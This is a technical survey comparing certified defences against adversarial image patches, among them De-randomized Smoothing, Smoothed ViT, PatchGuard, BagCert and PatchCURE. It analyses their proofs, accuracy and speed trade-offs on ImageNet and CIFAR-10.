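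De-randomized Smoothing is faster than randomized smoothing, the method it grew out of. Randomized smoothing protects against small changes to the whole image by adding random noise to many copies and taking a vote. There are too many possible noise patterns to try, so the system estimates the vote from a random sample, and its guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, such as 95%. An earlier defence by Levine and Feizi sampled scattered pixels instead. With 45 of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten digit, there are about $4 \times 10^{73}$ possible selections. Because a patch is a single connected square, De-randomized Smoothing can use strips of the image instead, and there are few enough strips to try every one. On CIFAR-10 this takes 32 passes instead of 10,000 to 100,000, and the guarantee is exact. Counting all the strips instead of sampling them also raised the best certified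 robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.4% to 57.4%.

Square blocks are an alternative to strips, but they need many more passes. A block can start at any pixel, which gives 224 × 224 = 50,176 ablations. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi took 851 seconds to label 5,000 images with blocks and 31 seconds with strips, and the blocks had slightly lower certified robust accuracy. On ImageNet, a 32-pixel patch can overlap 22% of the ablations with either 19-pixel strips or 75-pixel blocks. But in the 2021 preprint of *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, the share of images certified was up to five percentage points lower with blocks than with strips.

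### Dropping hidden tokens and skipping strips

Salman, Jain and colleagues' defence, Smoothed ViT, replaces the convolutional network with a vision transformer. The transformer cuts the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also records the square's position. A 224-pixel image gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. Because the tokens record position, the system can delete those for hidden squares and run the network on the rest. A 19-pixel strip usually touches two columns of squares, leaving 28 tokens, a seventh of the total. Deleting the others barely changes the network's accuracy on strips.

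For $N$ tokens, each a list of $d$ numbers, the arithmetic in one pass grows as

$$N^2 d + N d^2$$

The first term comes from attention, which compares every token with every other, and the second comes from layers that process each token separately. The second term dominates because $d$ is larger than $N$, so processing a seventh of the tokens takes roughly a seventh of the arithmetic. The 224 passes over strips should then take about as long as 32 passes over whole images. Salman and colleagues measured 31.5 seconds for 1,024 images, 33 times the 0.95 seconds that the same network took without a defence.

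They also reduced the number of strips. Neighbouring strips differ by only one column of pixels at each end, so the network usually gives them the same label, and leaving most of them out loses little information. With a stride of $s$, the system uses every $s$-th strip. If the strips are evenly spaced, a patch can meet at most

$$\Delta_s = \left\lceil \frac{m + b - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

of them. With a stride of ten and strips of 19 pixels, the patch meets at most five of about 22 strips, and the winner has to lead by more than ten votes. The required lead is still about 45% of the strips, as it was with all 224. (Because 224 is not a multiple of ten, strips that wrap around the edge lie closer together there and need a separate count.)

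The formula in the preprint has the stride where the strip width should be, but the preprint's results fit the version above. With 19-pixel strips and a stride of ten, ViT-B has the same certified robust accuracy, 36.9%, for patches covering 1% and 2% of the image. The corrected formula predicts this because a patch of either size can overlap up to five strips.

The table shows results on ImageNet for a patch covering 2% of the image. The last column shows each time divided by the time for the same network without a defence.

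| Network | Strip width (pixels) | Stride | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy | Seconds per 1,024 images | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19 | 1 | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 | 223 |
| ViT-S | 19 | 1 | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 | 35 |
| ViT-S | 37 | 1 | 67.1% | 30.7% | 20.6 | 52 |
| ViT-B | 19 | 1 | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 | 33 |
| ViT-B | 25 | 1 | 71.1% | 38.8% | 31.5 | 33 |
| ViT-B | 37 | 1 | 73.2% | 38.2% | 58.7 | 62 |
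| ViT-B | 19 | 5 | 69.0% | 37.7% | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| ViT-B | 19 | 10 | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| ViT-B | 37 | 5 | 73.1% | 36.4% | 11.8 | 12 |
| ViT-B | 37 | 10 | 72.6% | 36.1% | 5.9 | 6.2 |

With 19-pixel strips, a stride of ten makes ViT-B ten times faster and lowers certified robust accuracy by only 1.4 points. The loss depends on rounding. With 25-pixel strips and a stride of one, a patch overlaps 56 of the 224 strips. A stride of ten reduces the 56 to 5.6, which rounds up to six. The required lead then grows from half of the strips to more than half, and certified robust accuracy falls by 3.6 points, from 38.8% to 35.2%. This rounding probably explains why Salman and colleagues found that a longer stride sometimes raised certified robust accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

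### ECViT and ViP

Two later defences keep the vote over strips. One of them, ECViT, changes both the training and the way the network processes the strips (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022, *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*).

During training, the network has to reconstruct hidden parts of the image as well as name the object, which is meant to help it infer more about the whole scene from a strip. Chen and colleagues made the task harder in stages because reconstructing a whole photograph from one thin strip is too difficult to learn at once. In the first stage, the network sees about 60% of the image and reconstructs all of it. In the second, it sees 30% and reconstructs 60%. In the last, it sees a single strip and reconstructs the surrounding 30%.

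To speed up inference, ECViT places several strips side by side in one pass and lets each token attend only to tokens in its own strip. The strips can't influence one another, so the proof still holds. About six 37-pixel strips fit across the image, so the number of passes falls from 224 to 37. The total arithmetic is about the same as in Smoothed ViT because each pass handles six times as many tokens, but larger passes use a graphics processor more fully.

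It is unclear from the PatchCURE benchmark how much time this saves, because the latency and throughput that Xiang and colleagues measured for ECViT are inconsistent with each other.

Li, Zhang and Xie designed *ViP* (2022) to either recover the right label or only detect an attack. As a recovery defence, it raised certified robust accuracy on ImageNet by about two points over earlier work, according to the paper's abstract. In the benchmark, it needed 224 times as many operations as an undefended ViT-B in its robust setting and 23 times as many in its fast one. There are 224 strips at a stride of one and 23 at a stride of ten, so each pass must have taken as many operations as processing a whole image. The version that Xiang and colleagues tested therefore saved no computation by deleting tokens. Its fast setting had a clean accuracy of 75.3% and a certified robust accuracy of 38.3%.

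### Two measurements of the same defence

In the PatchCURE benchmark, the fastest version of Smoothed ViT ran 9 times slower than an undefended ViT-B, although Salman and colleagues describe the method as "close in speed to a standard (non-robust) ResNet".

The choice of network explains part of the disagreement. The claim fits ViT-S best, which has about a quarter as many parameters as ViT-B. With 19-pixel strips and a stride of ten, ViT-S takes about twice as long as an undefended ResNet-50 and has a clean accuracy of 62.2% and a certified robust accuracy of 30.3%. With the same settings, ViT-B takes 4.7 times as long as the ResNet-50 but only 3.3 times as long as an undefended ViT-B, so a large gap remains even when both comparisons use ViT-B.

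The stride was probably the same in both tests. A stride of ten gives 23 strips, and 23 passes over 19-pixel strips should take about 61 billion operations per image, close to the 63.3 billion the benchmark lists for the fast version. However, Xiang and colleagues report 67.3% clean and 33.0% certified accuracy, while Salman and colleagues report 68.3% and 36.9%, so some other detail may have changed.

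The benchmark's version needs 3.6 times as many arithmetic operations as an undefended ViT-B, close to the factor of 3.3 that Salman and colleagues report. The two teams differ in how efficiently their hardware did this work.

When Xiang and colleagues ran one image at a time, the fast version took 177 milliseconds, or 7.7 per strip. The undefended ViT-B took 7.5 milliseconds for a whole image. Deleting six-sevenths of the tokens saved no time because a strip with only 28 tokens leaves most of a graphics processor idle. Salman and colleagues processed 1,024 images at once on an A100, a data-centre card. Each pass then contained more than 28,000 tokens, enough to keep the processor busy, so the running time fell in line with the amount of arithmetic. The benchmark's batches of four images are between these two cases in size, and the factor of 9 is also between their results.

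The benchmark's code probably also ran the strips one after another. Smoothed ViT used slightly less memory than the undefended network, while PatchCleanser, which processes many masked copies together, used six times as much. Xiang and colleagues attribute the low memory use to the way the code handles strips. All 23 strips of an image contain about as many tokens as three or four whole images, so code that processed them together could probably avoid much of the delay.

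Two other differences between the tests matter less. The benchmark's throughput includes the time for loading images, which Salman and colleagues left out. Loading adds the same time to the defended and undefended systems, so including it would make the benchmark's factor smaller. The preprint's times for strides of five and ten are also exactly a fifth and a tenth of the times for a stride of one, down to the margins of error. The team probably calculated them instead of measuring them, which is reasonable for very large batches but would be misleading for single images.

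A slowdown of three to five times is therefore realistic for a service that labels images in bulk. For a camera that runs the existing code on one frame at a time, latency should match the benchmark's, which was 24 times that of the undefended network.

### How much a strip can show

Voting defences have become much more accurate since 2020. On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the image, De-randomized Smoothing had a clean accuracy of 44.4% and a certified robust accuracy of 14.0%. Depending on the setting, Smoothed ViT's clean accuracy in the benchmark ranged from 67.3% to 73.2% and its certified robust accuracy from 33.0% to 38.2%. ECViT reached 78.6% clean accuracy and 41.7% certified robust accuracy.

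Part of the improvement comes from better training. Salman and colleagues retrained the original defence with a ResNet-50, starting from an existing network and stopping before it began to memorise the training strips. This raised the two accuracies to 51.5% and 18.3%. Most of the rest comes from the vision transformer. A convolutional network combines information from neighbouring pixels first and must process the blank area around the strip, while attention can connect distant parts of the strip in every layer. Switching from whole images to 19-pixel strips lowered clean accuracy by 24.7 points for the ResNet-50 and 12.4 points for ViT-B.

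Even so, all of these defences still have much lower certified robust accuracy than PatchCleanser, and Gu et al. likewise conclude that masking has overtaken voting. PatchCleanser hides at most 16% of the image, even with two masks, whereas a 19-pixel strip shows the network only 8% of it and a 37-pixel strip 17%. The network has to name the object from that strip alone, and the vote can't combine evidence from different strips, such as an ear in one and a tail in another.

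Small objects suffer most. Salman and colleagues warn that accuracy may drop when the evidence for a label lies in a small region, since many strips will miss it. The vote condition shows how severe this can be. An object $v$ pixels wide appears in $v + b - 1$ strips. If the background gives no clue to the label, these are the only strips that can vote for it reliably, and they have to outnumber $2(m + b - 1)$. The object must therefore satisfy

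$$v > 2m + b - 1$$

With a 32-pixel patch and 19-pixel strips, an object has to be at least 83 pixels wide, more than a third of the image, to provide the lead of more than 100 votes needed for certification. A bird 40 pixels wide appears in only 58 strips, so it falls short even if the network recognises it in every one. The system may still label the bird correctly on a clean image, because 58 votes can win if the other 166 are split among many classes. This helps explain why voting defences have much higher clean accuracy than certified robust accuracy.

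Wider strips help the network but also let a patch affect more votes. With 37-pixel strips, a patch can overlap 68 of the 224 strips, and the required lead rises from 100 votes to 136. An object against an uninformative background then has to be at least 101 pixels wide to be certified. On ImageNet, the two effects nearly cancel out, and widening the strips from 19 to 37 pixels raised ViT-B's clean accuracy by 3.9 points but left its certified robust accuracy almost unchanged. The attacker gains more on CIFAR-10, where images are 32 pixels wide. Levine and Feizi found that widening the strips from four pixels to eleven raised clean accuracy from 84.0% to 92.3%, but lowered certified robust accuracy against a 5-pixel patch from 58.1% to 45.1%.

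## One pass per image: limiting what a patch can reach

De-randomized Smoothing runs the network 224 times because it treats each strip as a separate image. Neighbouring strips overlap almost completely, so most of these runs repeat earlier work. A convolutional network can avoid the repetition because it applies the same filters at every position. If the filters are small enough, each feature in the last layer depends on only one small square of pixels. One forward pass then gives hundreds of local predictions, and a patch can change only the predictions whose squares it touches. A vote or a protected sum over these predictions can support a proof without further passes.

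Three teams built defences on this idea at about the same time: *Clipped BagNet* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) and BagCert, from *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021).

### How many features a patch can reach

In an ordinary network, a small patch can influence almost every feature. The features in the last layer of ResNet-50 have receptive fields of 483 by 483 pixels, more than twice the width of a 224-pixel image. When designing PatchGuard, Xiang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of each ImageNet photograph and checked which label each feature gave on its own. The share of features that gave the wrong label rose from 59.9% to 84.4%, and the network as a whole misclassified 99.9% of the images. The patches also produced very large scores for the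 wrong class, which dominated the average over all features.

The defences therefore use BagNet or a similar network. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, designed BagNet to make a network's decisions easier to explain. They replaced many of ResNet-50's 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, which don't combine neighbouring positions. This reduced the receptive field to a square 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. BagNet computes a score for every class at each position, then averages the scores over all positions. A transformer can limit its receptive field in a similar way by restricting attention to small groups of tokens.

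BagNet's top five predictions included the correct label for 87.6% of ImageNet images with 33-pixel receptive fields, and for 80.5% with 17-pixel fields. Even small regions can be informative. For example, BagNet often recognised the tench, a large fish, from fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to photograph the fish while holding it up.

To count the features a patch can reach, take one axis of the image, with a patch $p$ pixels wide and receptive fields $r$ pixels wide. As with strips, there are $p + r - 1$ starting points at which a receptive field overlaps the patch. But receptive fields start only at every $s$-th pixel, where $s$ is the network's stride, so the patch can touch at most

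$$q = \left\lceil \frac{p+r-1}{s} \right\rceil$$

features along that axis. BagNet has a stride of eight pixels. For a 32-pixel patch, 17-pixel receptive fields give (32 + 17 − 1)/8 = 6 features per axis, and 33-pixel fields give (32 + 33 − 1)/8 = 8.

In two dimensions, the patch can corrupt a block of 36 features in BagNet-17, the version with 17-pixel fields. That is about 5% of the 26 × 26 = 676 features it produces for a 224-pixel image. In BagNet-33, the patch can corrupt 64 of 24 × 24 = 576 features, or 11%. In a vote over 19-pixel strips, the same patch can affect 22% of the votes.

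### Combining the features safely

Limiting how many features a patch can corrupt isn't enough if the network averages the scores from all features, because one enormous score could outweigh the rest. Each defence prevents this in a different way.

Clipped BagNet replaces each score $u$ with $\tanh(0.05u - 1)$, which lies between −1 and 1. A corrupted feature can then add at most 1 to a wrong class's total and subtract at most 1 from the correct class's total. If the patch reaches $K$ features, the correct class is guaranteed to win only if its lead, summed over the untouched features, exceeds $2K$. For BagNet-17, $K$ is 36, so the lead must exceed 72.

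The squeezing also weakens the evidence from uncorrupted features. Scores of 10 for the correct class and 0 for a rival become −0.46 and −0.76, a lead of 0.3, while a corrupted feature can give the rival a lead of 2. One corrupted feature can therefore cancel six or seven uncorrupted ones with scores like these.

PatchGuard discards suspicious evidence instead. It first sets all negative scores to zero. For each class, it slides a window over the features and discards the scores inside the window at the position where their total is highest. The window is as large as the block a patch can corrupt, 6 by 6 features for BagNet-17. PatchGuard then adds up the remaining scores for each class and returns the class with the highest total.

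The proof compares the most that a wrong class can score with the least that the correct class can score. Suppose the image shows a dog and the attacker wants the answer "cat". Let $t$ be the total cat score outside the corrupted block, which the attacker can't change, and $e$ the cat score the attacker creates inside it. The defence discards the window with the highest total, $e'$. The corrupted block is itself one of the possible windows, so $e'$ is at least as large as $e$, and

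$$t + e - e' \le t$$

If the attacker makes $e$ very large, the defence discards it. If the attacker keeps $e$ small enough to avoid this, the defence discards at least as much cat evidence elsewhere. Either way, the patch can't raise the final cat score above $t$.

The attacker can lower the score of the correct class, "dog", the most by erasing all the dog evidence inside the block. The defence then also discards the strongest window of the remaining dog evidence. If the dog evidence outside the block totals 820 and its strongest window holds 70, the final dog score is at least 750. If the cat score outside the block is 500, "dog" still wins. PatchGuard certifies the image if the correct class wins this comparison against every other class for every possible position of the block.

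PatchGuard discards a window for every class even when there is no patch. This does little harm because the evidence is usually spread over many features. On ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes, the defence lowered clean accuracy from 95.5% to 95.0%. Overestimating the patch size also has little effect on clean accuracy. When Xiang and colleagues prepared the defence for a patch covering 4.5% of the image instead of 1%, clean accuracy on ImageNette fell from 95.2% to 94.6%.

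BagCert reduces each local score to 0 or 1 and adds them up, much like a vote, except that one position can give a 1 to several classes. If the patch reaches $R$ positions, in the worst case they all give 0 to the correct class and 1 to a rival. The correct class is safe if its lead over every rival, counted only at the untouched positions, is greater than $R$. Metzen and Yatsura check this for each possible patch location.

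Checking each possible patch position separately certifies more images than the rule for strips, which requires a total lead of more than $2R$ because it assumes that every vote the patch reaches was correct before the attack. Xiang and colleagues give an example with eleven votes in a row, of which the third, sixth and ninth are wrong, and a patch that can change any three neighbouring votes. The correct label leads by 8 to 3, which is short of the lead of more than six that the rule requires. But any three neighbouring votes include one that is already wrong, so the attacker can change only two correct votes, and the correct label still wins by 6 to 5. On ImageNet, the same BagCert network certified 18.9% of images with the rule for strips and 22.9% when Metzen and Yatsura checked each position separately.

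### What the single pass costs

Combining the features takes very little arithmetic. For BagNet-17, PatchGuard's window has 21 × 21 = 441 possible positions, each covering 36 features. Adding up every window for all 1,000 classes takes about 16 million additions, a thousandth of the network's 15.8 billion operations. BagCert's check needs fewer additions per position, because a table of running totals gives the sum over any rectangle from four entries.

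The final linear layer, which turns features into class scores, adds more computation. An ordinary network averages its features first and applies this layer once, whereas PatchGuard computes class scores at all 676 positions. With 2,048 numbers per feature and 1,000 classes, this takes about 1.4 billion operations. In the PatchCURE benchmark, Xiang and colleagues list 15.8 billion operations for BagNet-17 and 17.5 billion for PatchGuard. The final layer probably accounts for most of the difference.

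In the original tests, PatchGuard took 16.6 milliseconds per image, compared with 12.1 for BagNet-17 alone and 11.8 for ResNet-50. Xiang and colleagues also applied the same window rule to strips, with a separate pass through a ResNet-50 for each strip. That version took 404.4 milliseconds, 24 times as long as PatchGuard. Classifying the strips took all but about 16 milliseconds of that time.

The slower version was also less accurate on ImageNet. Against a patch covering 2% of the image, it had a clean accuracy of 43.6% and a certified robust accuracy of 15.7%, while the BagNet version reached 54.6% and 26.0%. Much of the difference in certified accuracy comes from training. The team trained BagNet with the strongest evidence for the correct class masked out, which took too much computation to do with strips. Without this step, the BagNet version certified only 13.3% of images. On CIFAR-10,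 the strips did better. Repeated passes therefore don't guarantee higher accuracy if each one shows the network only a small part of the image.

BagCert labelled and certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 43 seconds on one graphics card, or 4.3 milliseconds per image. Its clean accuracy was 86% and its certified robust accuracy was 60% against a 5 by 5 patch. De-randomized Smoothing took 788 seconds with square blocks but 28 with vertical strips, because these images have 32 columns and its network was a quarter of the size. However, vertical strips offer almost no protection against low, wide patches. A patch 24 pixels wide and one pixel high touches most of the strips and reduced the method's certified accuracy to nearly zero. BagCert's certified accuracy stayed at 40% or more for every 24-pixel rectangle that Metzen and Yatsura tried. On ImageNet, BagCert certified the 50,000 validation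 images in about seven minutes, while PatchCleanser takes more than a day.

BagNet itself is slower than ResNet-50 because it shrinks the image less between layers and so has more positions to process. The difference in speed depends on the batch size. In the PatchCURE benchmark, with four images per batch, ResNet-50 was 1.5 times as fast as BagNet-17. Brendel and Bethge used batches of 64 and measured 570 images per second for ResNet-50 and 155 for BagNet, a factor of 3.7, which is close to the ratio of the two networks' operation counts. In a data centre that works with large batches, PatchGuard's overhead factor should therefore be about four instead of the benchmark's 1.7, but still well below 10.

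### Moving the work into training

The interval method of Chiang and colleagues also labels an image in one pass, but it doesn't restrict the receptive field. Instead, the developer has to train the network so that the range of possible scores stays narrow whatever the patch contains. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix $W$ and adds $b$. If the inputs have ranges with midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $\rho$, the outputs have

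$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad \rho' = |W|\rho$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The second formula assumes that every input can take its worst value at the same time. This is safe but usually too pessimistic, because the inputs depend on the same pixels and can't all vary independently. The excess builds up from layer to layer, and without special training the ranges soon become too wide to prove anything.

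Full training calculates these ranges for every patch position on every training image. A 5×5-pixel patch has 784 possible positions on a CIFAR-10 image. Training a small network on all of them took 46 hours of graphics-card time and gave a certified robust accuracy of 22.0%. Using ten random positions per image cut the time to 0.8 hours and the certified accuracy to 18.6%. Training a larger network on all positions would have taken almost 15 days, but shortcuts like this allowed Chiang and colleagues to train one, which reached 30.3%.

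Even so, the larger network's clean accuracy was only 47.8%, compared with about 89% after ordinary training. ImageNet is much harder for this method because a 32-pixel patch has 37,249 possible positions and there are about 1.3 million training images. Covering every position in one pass through the training set would take 48 billion interval calculations. Sampling positions during training would reduce that number, but certification would still have to cover every position. The ranges would also widen through more layers.

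### What a narrow view costs in accuracy

The table gives results from the PatchCURE benchmark on ImageNet, for a patch covering 2% of the image. The slowdown is relative to an undefended ResNet-50.

| Network or defence | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 80.1% | 0% | 1.0 |
| BagNet-17, undefended | 67.3% | 0% | 1.5 |
| BagNet-33, undefended | 73.0% | 0% | 1.5 |
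| BagNet-45, undefended | 74.7% | 0% | 1.6 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 1.7 |
| BagCert | 45.3% | 22.7% | 1.6 |
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% | 1.6 |

PatchGuard's clean accuracy is 25.5 points below ResNet-50's, partly because the benchmark's ResNet-50 and BagNets used newer training than the original PatchGuard. PatchGuard's clean accuracy rose to 60.4% when Xiang and colleagues applied it to their newly trained BagNet-17. Of the 25.5 points, the narrow receptive field accounts for 12.8 (from 80.1% to 67.3%), PatchGuard's way of combining features for 6.9 (from 67.3% to 60.4%), and the older training for the remaining 5.8.

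How the accuracy loss divides between the narrow view and the window rule depends on which training is the starting point. With the older training, ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.1%, BagNet-17 56.5% and PatchGuard 54.6%, so the narrow view lowered accuracy by 19.6 points and the window rule by 1.9. The window rule may have lowered it less in this case because the original team had trained the network with masked evidence. With either training, most of the loss comes from the narrow view. The same calculation isn't possible for BagCert, which uses a smaller network of its own design.

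Newer training raised certified robust accuracy much less, from 26.0% to 27.6%. Widening the receptive field doesn't solve this problem, as the next table shows for PatchGuard with the newly trained networks. The share of features reached comes from the formula above, assuming that BagNet-45 also has a stride of eight.

| Receptive field (pixels) | Features reached by the patch | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
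|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 5% | 60.4% | 27.6% |
| 33 | 11% | 67.2% | 24.0% |
| 45 | 19% | 67.9% | 16.0% |

A larger receptive field helps the network recognise objects but lets the patch corrupt more features, and the proof must assume that the attacker uses every corrupted feature in the worst possible way. Part of the loss comes from PatchGuard's window rule, because masking the features and checking whether the predictions agree certifies more images with the same networks.

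PatchGuard gives its guarantee without repeated passes, so the benefit of PatchCleanser's repeated passes is higher accuracy. In the fairest comparison, PatchGuard with the newly trained BagNet-17 handled 181.2 images per second, 17 times as many as PatchCleanser with a ResNet-50, but its clean accuracy was 18 percentage points lower and its certified accuracy 25 points lower.

The gap matters less for easier tasks. On ImageNette, Xiang and colleagues measured 95.0% clean accuracy and 86.7% certified robust accuracy for PatchGuard, against 99.6% clean accuracy for an undefended ResNet-50. At telling cats from dogs, PatchGuard reached 97.5% and 91.4%, with clean accuracy less than a percentage point below the undefended network's. A system that only has to distinguish a few very different classes may therefore need only one pass.

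## Splitting the network so that only part of it is repeated

PatchGuard deals with the patch after the network's last layer, and PatchCleanser masks it before the first. Xiang and colleagues designed PatchCURE so that a developer can place the masks at any layer in between. The layers before the masks run once per image, and only the later layers run again for each mask.

The developer takes an ordinary network with $L$ layers and picks a splitting point $k$. PatchCURE labels an image in three steps:

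1. The first $k$ layers process the whole image once and produce a grid of features.
2. The system hides a block of features with a mask, and the remaining $L-k$ layers turn the visible features into a label. It does this for every mask in a covering mask set.
3. Double-masking picks the answer from these labels, as in PatchCleanser.

With $k=0$, the system masks the image itself and is essentially PatchCleanser. With $k=L$, it repeats only the averaging of visible features and the final linear classifier. In ViT-B, that classifier multiplies 768 numbers by a set of weights for each of 1,000 classes, which takes under a million operations. The whole network takes 17.6 billion, so even dozens of repeats add almost no computation.

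### Local attention

Masking features does not work in an unmodified vision transformer. Attention lets every token use information from every other token, so a patch that covers one token can alter all 196 within a single layer. A mask would then have to hide the whole image to remove the patch's influence. Xiang and colleagues give this reason in their conference slides for restricting the layers before the mask.

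PatchCURE restricts the first $k$ layers with local attention. It divides the tokens into groups, and each token attends only to tokens in its own group. The other operations in a transformer layer handle each token separately, so they don't carry information between groups either. Because the groups stay the same from layer to layer, a group's features depend only on that group's pixels, however many local layers the network has. After layer $k$, attention is global, and the network can combine evidence from the whole image.

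Xiang and colleagues tested three ways of grouping the 14 by 14 tokens of ViT-B: full-height strips two tokens wide (14x2), full-height strips one token wide (14x1), and small squares (2x2). They calculated how many groups a patch can touch with the same formula as for PatchGuard, using the width of a group as both the receptive field and the stride. For a 32-pixel patch and 14x2 groups, which are also 32 pixels wide, this gives (32 + 32 − 1)/32, rounded up to two strips. There are seven strips, so a mask two strips wide has six possible positions, and six masks are enough.

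The table applies this calculation to all three groupings, with masks that move one group at a time, which is PatchCURE's default.

| Token group | Receptive field (pixels) | Groups a patch can touch | Masks | Hidden by one mask | Hidden by two masks, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14x2 | 224 by 32 | 2 of 7 | 6 | 29% | 57% |
| 14x1 | 224 by 16 | 3 of 14 | 12 | 21% | 43% |
| 2x2 | 32 by 32 | 4 of 49 | 36 | 8% | 16% |

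The 2x2 masks are 64 pixels wide, like the 36 masks that PatchCleanser uses by default.

Local attention hardly changes the speed of a pass. It reduces the number of token comparisons per layer from 196² = 38,416 to 5,488 with 14x2 groups and 784 with 2x2 groups, but these comparisons are a small part of the total arithmetic. The operation count stays at 17.6 billion with 14x2 groups and rises to 21.1 billion with 2x2 groups. The increase is consistent with each group having its own copy of the extra token that a transformer uses to summarise an image. Without any defence, the unmodified ViT-B handled 191.7 images per second, compared with 195.2 with 14x2 groups and 166.7 with 2x2 groups.

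The restriction lowers accuracy. With local attention in all 12 layers and no defence, clean accuracy fell from 83.7% to 79.4% with 14x2 groups, 77.4% with 14x1 and 72.7% with 2x2.

### Moving the proof from pixels to features

PatchCleanser's proof relies on one fact: when a mask hides the whole patch, the attacked image and the clean image become identical. The same holds for features if the mask hides every group that the patch touches. Write $S$ for the first $k$ layers and $G$ for the rest, and let $m^*$ be such a mask. The features outside the touched groups come from pixels that the attacker can't change, so

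$$S(x') \odot m^* = S(x) \odot m^*$$

for the clean image $x$ and every image $x'$ that an attacker can make from it. The rest of the proof carries over with features in place of pixels. PatchCURE certifies the image if

$$G(S(x) \odot m_0 \odot m_1) = y \quad \text{for all } m_0, m_1 \in \mathcal{M}$$

and double-masking then returns the correct label $y$ whatever the patch contains. The proof allows the features in the touched groups to take any values at all, including values that no real patch could produce. This makes it safe, though possibly stricter than necessary.

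Certifying an image takes one run of $S$, plus one run of $G$ for each distinct pair of masks. There are 21 such pairs with six masks, 78 with 12 and 666 with 36. In their instructions for repeating the experiments, Xiang and colleagues estimate that one of the main PatchCURE settings takes three days of computing and all the others together take 24 hours. The slow setting is presumably the one with 36 masks at the input, where every pair needs a full pass through the network.

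### How much the split saves

Xiang and colleagues measured PatchCURE's speed at different splitting points but gave no formula for it. A rough estimate follows from the design if every layer takes the same time. Suppose that masking at the input would take $N$ times as long as one undefended pass. The first $k$ layers run once, and the rest take $N$ times as long as usual, so the cost relative to the undefended network is

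$$\frac{k}{L} + N\left(1 - \frac{k}{L}\right)$$

With 14x2 groups and $k=0$, PatchCURE handled 19.7 images per second, so $N$ = 191.7/19.7 = 9.7. This one measurement is enough to estimate the speed at every other splitting point. The table compares the estimates with the measured speeds and gives ImageNet accuracies for a patch covering 2% of the image.

| Defence | $k$ | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy | Images per second, measured | Images per second, estimated |
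|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE, 14x2 | 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 | 192 |
| PatchCURE, 14x2 | 11 | 79.1% | 45.9% | 109.0 | 111 |
| PatchCURE, 14x2 | 10 | 79.8% | 46.2% | 77.2 | 78 |
| PatchCURE, 14x2 | 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 | 60 |
| PatchCURE, 14x2 | 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 | 36 |
| PatchCURE, 14x2 | 3 | 82.1% | 47.8% | 23.9 | 25 |
| PatchCURE, 14x2 | 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 | – |
| PatchCURE, 14x1 | 12 | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182.0 | – |
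| PatchCURE, 14x1 | 0 | 82.5% | 53.8% | 8.3 | – |
| PatchCURE, 2x2 | 12 | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158.1 | – |
| PatchCURE, 2x2 | 0 | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 | – |
| PatchCleanser, fast | – | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 | – |
| PatchCleanser, robust | – | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 | – |

The estimates are between 1% and 6% too high. The formula also works for CIFAR-10, where masking at the input with 36 masks ran at 3.8 images per second and the undefended network ran at 188.3. For 2x2 groups and $k=3$, it gives 5.0 images per second, the same as the measured speed.

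$N$ is nearly ten, even though there are only six masks, partly because some images need a second round. At $k=6$, the operation count is 4.3 times that of an undefended pass, which works out at 7.7 runs of the repeated half per image. Each run also takes about a third longer than its share of an undefended pass, much as PatchCleanser's passes do. Easier images need fewer second rounds. With the same setting, PatchCURE handled 44.4 images per second from CIFAR-10, compared with 34.4 from ImageNet.

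The formula also shows why splitting the network in the middle doesn't save much. With $N$ at 9.7, moving the masks from the input to the sixth of 12 layers only reduces the computation from 9.7 to about 5.4 times the undefended network's. The system can repeat at most one transformer layer if it is to use less than twice the undefended network's computation. With 36 masks, $N$ is about 96, and repeating the last layer alone would make the system take almost nine times as long as the undefended network.

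### What the repeated layers buy

At its fastest, PatchCURE runs almost as fast as the undefended network and 90 times as fast as PatchCleanser. Its clean accuracy is 4.2 percentage points lower than PatchCleanser's, and its certified robust accuracy is 16.9 points lower. It still certifies more ImageNet images than any voting defence in the same benchmark, the best of which, ECViT, certifies 41.7%.

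PatchGuard is about as fast but certifies only 26.0% of images. Most of the improvement comes from replacing PatchGuard's window rule with masks, as Xiang and colleagues showed by applying both to the same transformers. PatchGuard's rule certified 23.1% of images with 14x2 groups and 33.0% with 2x2 groups, while double-masking certified 44.2% and 46.8%. PatchGuard's rule probably certifies fewer images because its proof assumes that the correct class loses the evidence in two blocks of features while a rival loses the evidence in only one. A mask hides the same features from every class.

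With 14x2 groups, repeating more layers brings only small gains. Moving the masks from the last layer to the input adds 3.9 points of clean accuracy and 3.6 points of certified accuracy, but makes the system almost ten times slower. Most of the gain comes from repeating the later layers. Repeating just the last one adds 1.7 points of certified accuracy, while going from $k=6$ to $k=0$ adds 0.3 points and takes 75% longer. For most uses there is little reason to repeat more than half of this network.

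Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained and tested PatchCURE themselves, with 14x1 groups and $k=6$. Their version had 81.4% clean accuracy and 53.4% certified robust accuracy, compared with 82.5% and 53.8% for the original team's version with masks at the input. They don't report their version's inference speed, but the formula gives about 16 images per second, roughly twice as fast as masking at the input.

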